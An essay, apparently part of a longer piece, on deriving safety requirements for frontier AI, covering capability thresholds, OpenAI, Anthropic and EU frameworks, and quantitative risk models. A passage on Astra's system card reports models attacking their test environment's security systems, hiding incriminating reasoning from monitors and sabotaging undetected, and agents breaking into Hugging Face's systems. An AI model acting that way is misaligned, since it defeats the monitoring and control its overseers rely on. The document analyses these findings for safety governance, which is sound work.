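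Feakins and colleagues also find that writers on frontier models are inconsistent about what counts as a hazard. Clymer and colleagues, whose 2024 framework influenced much of this work, consider only catastrophes that cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask whether giving a model the wrong goal, a well-established hazard, becomes a hazardous event only when the damage reaches that scale, and who would decide. They describe deriving safety requirements as one of the biggest challenges for advanced AI, because it lacks the regulations and standards that other industries derive them from.

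In their own sketch of a safety argument, Feakins and colleagues choose threats differently. They start from the goal that a frontier model must not lead to catastrophic impact, and take two of the many possible hazardous events as examples. One is that the model can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The other is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developer's aims while pursuing others. They don't rank these threats by how easy they are, and deceptive alignment involves no outside attacker to describe.

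For each event, they ask what the developer did during development, at release and afterwards. For weapons, they trace the ability to the training data, which is too large to clear of all relevant information. The developer therefore trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, adds more protection because that training is imperfect, and decides whether to accept the remaining risk. This connects the threat to design decisions much better than the cyber template does. But it doesn't provide a figure for testers to check, like the apprentice baseline, or a way for developers to find the other hazardous events.

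An inability argument doesn't need all of the analysis that Feakins and colleagues want. If a model gives attackers no useful help, the developer doesn't need to know how often they attack or how well a power station's operators defend it. Goemans and colleagues present their template as a proof of concept and say that some of its claims could turn out to be false. They regard uncertainty about completeness as perhaps the central challenge for safety cases of this kind. They wanted to write down reasoning that developers had left implicit, so that others could find its weak points. The criticism of the claim about novel attacks suggests that they succeeded, since critics could notice the missing argument only because the step was written down.

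The argument that a model is unable to help cause serious harm works only while models stay below the ceiling. Buhl and colleagues predicted in 2024 that frontier models would eventually cross dangerous thresholds if they kept improving, and that safety cases would then need other arguments. In early 2025, Barrett and colleagues still thought an inability argument might be adequate for the models of the time. Several of the newer safety case sketches that Feakins and colleagues list are for models that could do serious harm, and they deal with safeguards against misuse or ways to control the model. Once a model scores above the apprentice baseline, its developer can no longer argue inability and has to show that something else prevents the harm.

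## How does a capability threshold become a requirement?

Several developers have published safety frameworks that state what they will do once a model can help attackers. Each framework sets capability thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards or a halt.

A capability threshold is only a trigger, like the mark on a river gauge at which a town closes its flood gates. The engineer who builds the gates needs a separate requirement for how much water they must hold back. The cyber inability template required the model to stay under a ceiling, whereas a safety framework allows the model to pass the threshold and then places the safety requirements on the safeguards around it.

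### From a threat model to a safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical work, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The framework starts from severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

OpenAI sets thresholds for an ability only if five conditions are met. There must be a plausible route from the ability to a harm, testers must be able to measure the ability, and the harm must be severe. The harm must also be one that people could not have caused with the tools available in about 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. A tenfold dosing error fails at least two of these conditions, because it injures one patient at a time and people made the same mistake long before 2021.

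For each ability, OpenAI writes a threat model and sets two thresholds. "High" means the model significantly increases an existing risk. "Critical" means it could create a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. The cybersecurity thresholds are as follows.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and use of valuable vulnerabilities | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction |
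| Harm OpenAI fears | Many more attacks of existing kinds, which could give attackers an advantage over defenders | A catastrophe caused by one attacker, for example through military or industrial systems |
| What OpenAI must do | Secure the model, guard against misuse before release, and guard against harmful actions by the model itself before using it widely inside the company | Halt development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |

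OpenAI tests each model with automated tasks before release. It sets "indicative thresholds" in advance, scores that suggest the model may have reached High or Critical capability. To find out what a determined attacker could achieve, testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses and give it the best software tools available. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capability, because someone may later find a way to make the model perform better.

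The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's top management can accept or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

OpenAI then sets the safety requirements. It identifies the plausible ways the planned release could cause severe harm and chooses safeguards against each. For each safeguard, it decides what to measure and what result is required. Suppose one route to harm is a criminal asking the model to break into a power company's network. OpenAI might require a monitor to detect at least 99 in 100 such requests in a test, and staff to close the account within an hour. (Both numbers are invented.) A tester could check these requirements, and a reader could trace them to a harm.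 They apply to the monitor and the staff, so the model itself could still meet the High threshold.

This resembles allocation in a car much more than the cyber inability template does, because it considers what several protections achieve together. OpenAI must also review its safeguards if it changes how it releases the model, for example by publishing the weights or letting customers train the model further.

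The method sets no figure for how much protection is enough. The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and the Safety Advisory Group judges whether they do. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praises the 2025 version for explaining more clearly how tests and safeguards fit together. But it objects that the sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance, so OpenAI hasn't committed itself to much. The hospital could calculate how many errors its checking software was allowed to miss because it had a figure to start from, the two dangerous leaflets a year it would tolerate, but OpenAI's advisers have no such published figure.

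### Where the passing scores come from

OpenAI's indicative thresholds are numbers, but the company doesn't calculate them from an amount of harm. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on OpenAI's most capable model at the time, explains how the company chose the thresholds for biology. A model is High in this field if it can give meaningful help to a novice who wants to create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI believes one of the main obstacles for a novice is practical laboratory skill, especially troubleshooting failed experiments, so it tests the model with four sets of questions about laboratory work and compares its scores with those of experts.

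| Test | Indicative threshold | Basis for the threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems, some with images | 31% | Estimate of what an expert at the 80th percentile scores | 56% | 63% |
| Errors in published laboratory methods | 54% | Expert at the 80th percentile | 41% | 45% |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to look up | 80% | Most common expert answer to each question | 63% | 90% |
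| Errors in unpublished laboratory methods | 36% | Expert at the 80th percentile | 48% | 63% |

Astra often refused to answer these questions because OpenAI had trained it to be cautious. OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers so that this caution doesn't hide what the model knows. On the 60-question test of practical knowledge, this adds 16 correct answers and takes Astra over the threshold. With three of the four scores above their thresholds, OpenAI took the precaution of treating the model as High.

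Counting refusals this way is a sensible safety margin. It also deals with one weakness of a ceiling on ability, which is that a badly run test makes the model look safer. The thresholds are harder to defend. A model that scores as well as a good virologist knows a lot about virology, but the score doesn't show how much more likely a novice with the model is to make a weapon. OpenAI says that further laboratory trials with people might change its conclusion. It also thinks two of the tests may have become so easy that they no longer distinguish newer models from one another.

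The thresholds for Critical are less certain still. The danger at this level is a model that could help an expert design a new pathogen, or make a biological threat from start to finish without human help. In one test, the model predicts how well various coronaviruses can enter the cells of different mammals. OpenAI says that setting a threshold for this task was difficult, and it settled on 0.75 after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra scored 0.42 and a version trained not to refuse scored 0.45, both far below the threshold. Astra also fell short on the other three tests, but on one of them the margin was small. It scored 0.53 at predicting how well variants of a virus shell would package, where the threshold was 0.60, so it would have exceeded a threshold of 0.50. The conclusion that Astra isn't Critical in biology also depends on these tasks being good substitutes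 for designing a pathogen.

OpenAI also reports a mistake in an older test that it has now retired. The model had to find the one protein in a group of five that would attach to a target, without being told that there was only one. Some earlier versions of the model inferred that there was only one because a label in the test software included the words "single true".

### A precaution in February 2026

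OpenAI first applied the High cyber threshold in February 2026, to a programming model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) traces the tests back to real events. The company studied past cyber incidents that involved severe harm and found that the attackers had needed three skills each time. They could discover advanced vulnerabilities, automate an attack from beginning to end, and work consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid detection. OpenAI chose one test for each skill:

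- professional capture-the-flag exercises, for discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities
- CVE-Bench, a public set of real flaws in web applications, for consistency
- Cyber Range, a set of practice networks that the model has to attack in several steps

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. It completed 12 of the 15 Cyber Range scenarios, compared with 8 for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. In one scenario, it had to notice that a server was running altered software, find a copy of it, figure out how it worked, and use a flaw in it to take over the server. Earlier models had managed this only when testers gave them part of the answer.

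OpenAI treated the model as High without concluding that it was, because it couldn't rule it out. The company considers the three tests necessary but not sufficient, because the practice networks had no active defenders and were tidier than real ones. A Cyber Range pass also requires only one success in 16 attempts, so a model that succeeded 5% of the time would have a 56% chance of passing. Irregular, a security company, tested the model on a harder set of multi-stage attacks, and the model solved none. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put the classification more bluntly, calling it the first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026).

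Treating doubt as a reason for safeguards is cautious, but the doubt arose only because GPT-5.3-Codex passed every test. If a model fails one, OpenAI can conclude that it isn't High and release it without the extra safeguards. GPT-5.2-Codex had stayed below High because it wasn't consistent enough. It scored 87% on CVE-Bench, the test OpenAI associates with consistency, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the difference is about 3 runs in 102. GPT-5.2-Codex also did worse on Cyber Range, so its CVE-Bench score may not be what kept it below High. But a poorly run test could still lead OpenAI to classify a dangerous model as below High.

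The wording of the threshold has varied too. In an earlier post on cyber resilience, OpenAI described a High model as one that can attack well-defended systems through flaws unknown to their makers, or that can "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions. A model that only helped skilled attackers with such an intrusion would meet this description, but the Preparedness Framework requires the model to automate the work.

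Once OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, it had to add safeguards before release. It trained the model to refuse to help with unauthorised, destructive actions. A monitor checked prompts, outputs and tool use for signs of dangerous activity. Accounts could accumulate strikes, and experts reviewed the serious cases. People who often used the riskiest functions had to verify their identity. OpenAI designed these measures around sustained campaigns by capable attackers because it had concluded that single actions are a poor guide to this kind of risk.

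### From High to Critical

Six months later, OpenAI faced the same question about the Critical threshold. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out that Astra, a model it was still developing, had reached this level. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached it.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's conclusion | What it required |
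|---|---|---|
| 5 February | GPT-5.3-Codex may be High | Refusal training, monitoring, penalties for accounts, and identity checks for frequent users of risky functions |
| 7 August | Astra may be Critical | Isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, stronger protection of the weights, and monitoring of all work in which Astra acts as an agent. Work that did not comply had to pause |
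| 1 September | Astra is Critical | Safeguards against malicious users and against unauthorised actions by the model, both in development and after release. A small group of testers gets the most advanced cyber functions first |

The evidence for Critical came from tests and from expert-led attacks on real software. Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark for exploiting known flaws. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in the model's training data, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, a component of the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on it than OpenAI's previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two unreported flaws. In the expert-led attacks, Astra broke out of a well-defended browser and took control of the computer running it. It also gained full control of a well-defended operating system from an ordinary user account.

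These results are serious, but they concern only a few products, whereas the threshold refers to flaws of every severity in "many" critical systems. OpenAI therefore had to judge how far the results would generalise, and it chose the more cautious answer.

Some of the requirements came from a security incident rather than the threshold. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cyber test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI responded by stopping some of its training for two weeks, as it explained on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

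OpenAI's new monitoring rules are among the most specific requirements it has published. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the activity seems to have crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the staff responsible, who are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it covers.

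An auditor could test whether staff meet the 30-minute limit by staging an intrusion. But OpenAI doesn't explain why it chose 30 minutes. The supplier of the steering chip could calculate its time limit from how long the steering can malfunction before the driver loses control. A comparable calculation for Astra would start from how quickly it could do serious damage outside OpenAI's network.

It's also unclear how closely OpenAI followed its own rule for a Critical model, which is to halt development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In February, it treated the model as High when it couldn't rule that level out, but when it couldn't rule out Critical in August, it paused only the Astra work that didn't comply with its new controls. By the time it classified Astra as Critical, it had concluded that the safeguards were sufficient. The announcements describe many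 controls but no general Critical standard that an outsider could check them against. OpenAI said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. It announced in August 2026 that it would revise it, but it seems not to have published a new version before it classified Astra.

For misuse, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, and the requests were deliberately difficult. Filters outside the model may also stop some of the requests it didn't refuse. But without a published target, a reader can't tell whether 91.5% is enough.

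To test for unauthorised actions, OpenAI gave the models very hard tasks in a simulated environment where they could attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. OpenAI later added a caution to Astra's system card that seeing no failures in these tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

The system card also reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Astra has more control over this reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When testers instructed it to evade the monitors, it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break safety rules overall. Still, more capable models may weaken one of the safeguards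 that the threshold is meant to trigger, so a monitor that was good enough for one model has to be tested again for the next.

OpenAI has since applied requirements earlier in development. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. OpenAI now writes safety cases and trains frontier models without live internet access. It has also held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model needs more time to meet OpenAI's safety standards.

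### Thresholds at other developers

Google DeepMind and Anthropic use the same kind of chain under different names. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels" and runs tests meant to warn the company before a model reaches one. Anthropic used to group its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, named after the levels of protection in biological laboratories. In May 2025, it applied the third level to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, before establishing that the model needed it. OpenAI took a similar precaution with GPT-5.3-Codex.

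Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and the policy now has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for new ones. According to Anthropic's September 2026 system card, Claude Opus 5.5 has reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

This looks much like OpenAI's finding that Astra is High but not Critical in biology. Both companies set a lower threshold for help with known threats and a higher one for help with new threats, and both place their models between the two. But each company wrote its own definitions and decides for itself when a model meets them, so neither result confirms the other. If one company found that its model had crossed the higher threshold, an outsider couldn't tell from the label alone whether that model was more dangerous than the other company's or its developer was more cautious.

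### How European law handles the missing context

The EU AI Act uses different methods for products with a defined use and for the most capable general-purpose models. For a high-risk system, such as software that ranks job applicants, the law starts from the "intended purpose", which is the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as stated in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. The provider must address the risks of using the system for that purpose and of reasonably foreseeable misuse. This is close to the classical derivation, since the provider must describe a context before assessing the risks.

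A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose from which to derive requirements. The EU AI Act instead imposes extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. These developers must test their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. The amount of computing is a crude trigger for these duties because it doesn't measure what a model can do.

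The EU Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign its safety chapter must consider four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. For each, they must describe scenarios that could lead to harm and define measurable risk tiers, mainly in terms of what a model can do. They must also leave a safety margin and explain how they use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. If it is not, they may not go ahead until they have reduced it.

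The Code therefore requires developers to publish more of the reasoning that leads from a harm to a safeguard, but it lets them choose where the tiers begin and how much risk to accept. OpenAI (2026), for example, published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to meet the Code and California's law on frontier AI, and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

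The highest cyber tier in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework repeats the Critical threshold from its Preparedness Framework almost word for word, although the two documents address very different amounts of harm. The Frontier Governance Framework covers incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage, while the Preparedness Framework covers thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If OpenAI had calculated the threshold from the amount of harm, a financial limit at least a hundred times lower would probably have produced a lower capability threshold. A model that can't attack many critical systems might still be able to shut down one hospital network and cause 50 deaths. OpenAI might reply that its lower tiers and other safeguards cover such cases, but the nearly identical wording suggests that it chose the threshold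 by judging which abilities seemed dangerous, and attached the amount of harm separately.

Some of the tiers are also unfinished. OpenAI calls most of its tiers for loss of control exploratory. It has no tiers for harmful manipulation, which it thinks developers can address better by monitoring a model in use than by testing it beforehand.

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Under its timetable, the European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. The Commission can demand information and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies don't yet have to meet the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which are the part of the law that most resembles classical safety engineering.

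### The comparison with safety integrity levels

Capability thresholds resemble the safety integrity levels used in other industries. An integrity level sets how rigorously engineers must design and test a safety function. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard, has four levels, from A to D. Engineers determine the level by rating how severe the injuries could be, how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter, and how easily the driver could avoid the harm.

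A fault that makes the steering turn by itself could kill, would be dangerous on almost any journey, and couldn't be corrected in time by most drivers. It gets the top rating on all three of the standard's scales, so the steering is assigned level D. If the same fault could occur only in a situation that drivers meet much less often, two steps down the standard's scale, the level would fall to B. Level D sets a target of less than 1 random hardware failure in 100 million hours and requires stricter software development methods.

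OpenAI's thresholds include a rating for severity but little that corresponds to the other two ratings. The company doesn't publish an estimate of how many people would try to use a model for a major cyberattack, and it considers defenders only in general terms, such as "hardened targets". This difference is understandable, because the number of future attackers is much harder to estimate than how often drivers use motorways. As a result, High and Critical describe the model's ability, whereas level D describes the risk from a fault in a particular car.

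Engineers can disagree about their ratings too, particularly about what an ordinary driver can control. But they must all use the same scales, and a car maker can't change the definition of level D by itself. For functions at that level, the standard also requires people outside the management of the department that did the work to do some of the reviews. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of the company's own leaders, although outside organisations carry out some of the tests.

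A developer can change its thresholds whenever it likes, as Anthropic did in February 2026. In 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk because persuasion no longer fitted its definition of severe harm, and it moved nuclear and radiological threats to a category for further research. Such changes can be improvements. The first version of OpenAI's framework dates from 2023, when nobody had much experience of testing these abilities, and an international standard written then might have taken years to correct. But a developer under commercial pressure can use the same freedom to remove a requirement that it's about to fail.

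OpenAI has also reserved the right to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It may do this only if the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. The reasoning is that strict safeguards on one model achieve less when attackers can use another. Under ISO 26262, by contrast, a car maker can't reduce the integrity level of its steering because a rival's steering is worse.

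## Can requirements be calculated backwards from a tolerable level of harm?

Capability thresholds describe what a model can do, but not how much harm its developer will accept. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) proposed starting from the harm. They define a risk threshold as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that an organisation will accept. To take an invented example, a developer might decide that releasing a model must not raise the yearly chance of a $1 billion cyberattack by more than 1 percentage point.

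The same ability can carry very different risks, depending on how many people would misuse it and how well their targets are defended. Koessler and colleagues found that developers mostly asked whether an ability could cause large-scale harm and paid little attention to how likely that was. They add that developers who set a separate threshold for each ability may accept much more risk from one than from another without noticing. Measuring the risk from each ability in expected deaths or dollars would let developers compare them.

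Koessler and colleagues recommend using both risk thresholds and capability thresholds. The developer first sets a risk threshold. It then models the routes to harm to find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed that threshold, and the safeguards that would bring the risk back down. That level of ability becomes the capability threshold. They recommend that developers rely mainly on the capability threshold when deciding whether to release a model, because developers can test abilities much more reliably than they can estimate risks.

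### Solving for the safeguards

For deliberate misuse, the calculation in its simplest form is:

expected added harm = number of actors × attempts each × rise in the chance of success × damage per success

This resembles the calculation for the car's camera, with attackers in place of pedestrians. It uses the rise in an attack's chance of success because some attacks would succeed without the model. If the model also attracts new attackers or lets each one attack more often, the developer has to calculate the total harm with the model and subtract the total harm without it.

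Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 criminal groups use a model for ransomware attacks, in which they lock a company's files and demand payment. Each group makes 10 attempts a year. Without safeguards, the model raises the chance that an attempt succeeds from 2% to 7%, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected added harm is 1,000 × 10 × 0.05 × $200,000, or $100 million a year.

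If the tolerable amount is $5 million a year, the safeguards must prevent 95% of the added harm. The model can therefore give useful help in no more than 1 attack in 20. But an attacker whose request fails can try again. If each attacker makes 10 independent tries and needs only one to work, the safeguards must stop about 199 tries in 200.

The developer can then divide this requirement among its safeguards. It could, for instance, train the model to refuse 90% of these requests and require a filter to catch 95% of the rest, which would let through 1 in 200. As with the radar that backs up a camera, the filter's 95% has to be measured on requests that the model failed to refuse, not on harmful requests in general. A tester could check both figures, and a reader could trace them back to the $5 million.

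### Four uncertain numbers

The result is only as accurate as the four inputs. If each could be three times too high or too low, each has a ninefold range, and their product has a range of 9^4, or about 6,600-fold. The added harm in the ransomware example could then be anywhere from $1.2 million to $8.1 billion a year. The model would need no safeguards at the low end of that range, but at the high end they would have to stop all but 1 attack in about 1,600.

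The four inputs are unlikely to all be wrong by that much in the same direction. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and a typical calculation gives a range of a factor of 9 either way instead of 81. The added harm would then be between $11 million and $900 million, and the safeguards would have to stop between 55% and 99.4% of attacks, which is still too wide a range to design for. The errors may also not be independent, since a model that proves more useful than expected will probably attract more attackers.

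### Asking experts for the missing numbers

The cyber template described routes to harm without quantifying them. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) observes that researchers have often developed scenarios and numerical estimates separately. Some have since tried to combine the two by asking experts to estimate the quantities that nobody can measure.

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried this for one step of an attack on a large company. In this step, criminals who have tricked an employee by email must create malicious software and get it to work on the company's systems. The researchers told experts that the criminals had a 25% chance of success without AI, then showed them five tasks from Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks. The fastest human teams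 had taken between 7 minutes and five and a half hours to solve these five. For each task, the experts estimated the criminals' chance of success with an AI model that could solve that task but nothing harder.

The experts put the chance at 30–35% with the models of the time, and at 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks. Only seven experts completed the study, and the researchers discarded answers from two who had misunderstood the question. The experts worked in two groups, which reached different conclusions. One group thought many criminals have limited technical skills and would gain a lot from such a model. The other thought neat, isolated puzzles reveal little about the messy work of building real malware. Murray and colleagues conclude that more exercises of this kind won't help, because the experts disagree about what the scores mean.

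In December, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) published a larger study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, which models nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model combines the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance of success and the damage. The researchers multiply the chances of completing each necessary step to get the chance of success, so an attack with three steps, each with a 50% chance, would succeed 12.5% of the time.

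The researchers first estimated the harm without AI, from incident data and expert reviews. Experts then estimated how each input would change at different benchmark scores, giving a best guess and a plausible range. A computer drew values from these ranges many times to produce a spread of possible harms.

This takes a lot of expert time. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The nine experts worked on only one kind of attack, ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses, which required 50 estimates from each of them. For the other eight kinds of attack, the researchers prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five experts with different backgrounds.

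With the best AI of the time, the expected harm rose in seven of the nine cases. It fell in the other two, partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. Some of the fall also came from the method, because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which lowered the average. For the ransomware attacks that both groups assessed, the human experts predicted a much larger increase in harm, sometimes more than ten times larger. The human experts disagreed with one another more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than about probabilities.

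Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Their models assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders don't respond with new protections. The method also works less well for attacks that nobody carries out yet. The current number of attackers is zero, so experts can't estimate how much AI will multiply it and have to guess the new number directly.

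### Measuring safeguards in days

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) use a similar calculation to argue that a dangerous model can be safe enough with its safeguards in place. Their main claim is that the expected harm added by an AI assistant stays below a threshold, T. They consider only novices (people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000) who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

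Clymer and colleagues measure the strength of safeguards by how much of an attacker's time they use up. A team of testers tries to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long this takes. It adds time for penalties such as losing an account. The developer then calculates the risk as:

risk = number of attempts × damage per success × average chance of success

The chance of success depends on how long someone works on the attack, and the average accounts for how long different people are willing to spend. The developer calculates the risk with and without the assistant, and the difference must stay below T.

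Suppose, again with invented numbers, that someone is willing to spend 100 days on an attack. Their chance of success is 1% without the model and 5% with an unprotected one. If it takes 60 days to get past the safeguards, they have only 40 days left for the attack. If 40 days with an unprotected model would give a 1.5% chance, the safeguards reduce the increase due to the model from 4 percentage points to half a point. A developer that can tolerate a half-point increase can therefore require safeguards that take such a person at least 60 days to get past.

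This requirement must also hold after release, when many more people look for weaknesses and share what they find. In Clymer and colleagues' safety case, the developer keeps testing and has one month to fix the problem if the risk is heading above T. They chose the month arbitrarily but show how to check whether it is long enough. In a simulation with example values, a technique that defeated all the safeguards at once took three months to push the risk above T, because attackers needed time to use it.

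Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They say some of its assumptions are false, although developers can choose cautious values. Too much caution would produce false alarms and burden developers. The approach also works poorly when a few answers are enough to cause serious harm, because the developer may not have time to respond.

### One threshold for every developer

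If each developer chose its own value for T, their safety cases would still be hard to compare. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes common minimum thresholds based on expected harm. Expected harm is the number of attacks times the chance of success times the harm per success, adjusted by a multiplier for how the developer releases the model. The multiplier is 1 for a public API, lower for restricted access, and can be higher for published weights.

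California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define catastrophic risk as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. Anterola and colleagues use this definition as a benchmark and compare it with an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. If a model increased cybercrime by 0.5%, the added harm could be from $0.5 billion to $5 billion, so nobody could tell whether it exceeded the $1 billion threshold.

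Anterola and colleagues caution that the two figures aren't fully comparable, because California's law counts property damage from a single incident, while the estimate covers a whole year and includes spending on defence. They describe the values in their cyber calculation as illustrations. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to justify any number. For models that automate AI research, they propose a threshold based on whether a model speeds up AI progress beyond its existing trend, rather than calculating harm.

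### One in a million and tens of per cent

McDermid and colleagues point out a gap between engineering targets near one in a million and safeguard failure rates in the tens of per cent. The gap is less alarming than it looks, because the engineering target covers all operations, almost all of them ordinary, while the safeguard tests count only deliberate attempts to make the safeguards fail.

Suppose that 1 conversation in 10 million is a serious attempt to get help with an attack, and that 30% of these attempts succeed. Only 3 conversations in 100 million would then end in a dangerous answer, which is well below one in a million. But a service with a billion conversations a year would help 30 attackers a year. Whether that is tolerable depends on what they can do with the help. In the ransomware example, most attacks fail even with the model's help, but a single successful biological attack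 could kill thousands of people.

Engineers can often assume that random faults in a part occur at a steady rate, but the rate of successful attacks can rise as attackers learn from their failures and share methods that work. A safeguard that stops 99% of attempts in one month may stop far fewer in the next.

McDermid and colleagues suggest setting targets for each protection instead of for the final harm, since even one catastrophe seems too many. If several protections have to fail before anyone is hurt, a developer can tolerate some failures of each. Two independent protections that each fail 1 time in 10 would fail together 1 time in 100. But if both rely on the same model, the same trick might defeat both.

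### Are uncertain numbers better than none?

Goemans and colleagues kept the threshold in their cyber template qualitative. They argued that linking test scores to a number would suggest "a level of calculability and rigour" that was not achievable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) raises a related concern about simplified risk scores, because a single risk may involve a family of interacting scenarios.

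A developer could also choose values for the uncertain inputs that give it the answer it wants. Koessler and colleagues recognise this incentive. They suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that developers ask separate assessors to estimate different steps so that no single assessor estimates the whole risk.

Advocates of numbers reply that qualitative thresholds rest on the same guesses, left unstated. A developer that decides its model gives attackers no "meaningful uplift" has already judged how much the model helps and how much help matters. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) argues that such phrases are too imprecise to enforce consistently. Murray and colleagues add that publishing numbers lets experts see exactly where they disagree, and Clymer and colleagues think an uncertain risk model is generally more helpful than none.

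*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes testing a threshold by whether several evaluators with the same resources agree on whether a model has crossed it. A vaguely worded threshold would probably fail this test, and a numerical one might too. In the Cybench study, both groups of experts had the same materials but gave different estimates.

The advocates are right that developers can't avoid these guesses, but writing them down doesn't make the result accurate enough to use as a pass mark. The calculation is more dependable for comparisons, because some of the least certain inputs cancel out. Suppose a new model raises attackers' chance of success by twice as much as the old one did. If the number of attacks and the damage per success stay the same, the safeguards must let through half as many attacks to keep the added harm the same, however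 many attackers there are.

Like the wildfire team's comparison with an existing service, this treats the old level of harm as tolerable. The choice of comparison also matters. Koessler and colleagues warn that if developers measure their models against the risks they expect from competitors, each could use the others' expected recklessness to justify its own.

### Who decides what is tolerable?

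In aviation and nuclear power, regulators set the limits. Under the US aviation regulator's guidance, failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. Britain's nuclear regulator considers a plant's risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per year of operation and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. Between these limits, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

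These limits also reflect value judgements. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion across industries and countries. Some regulators have set limits by consulting the public, comparing the risk with those people already accept, or weighing costs against benefits, but many seem to have just copied limits from elsewhere.

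For frontier models, developers largely make this decision themselves, often without stating a number. Even in Clymer and colleagues' safety case, T may come from the developer's own safety framework. The California and New York laws define how severe an event must be to count as a catastrophe, but they don't set a tolerable probability for one.

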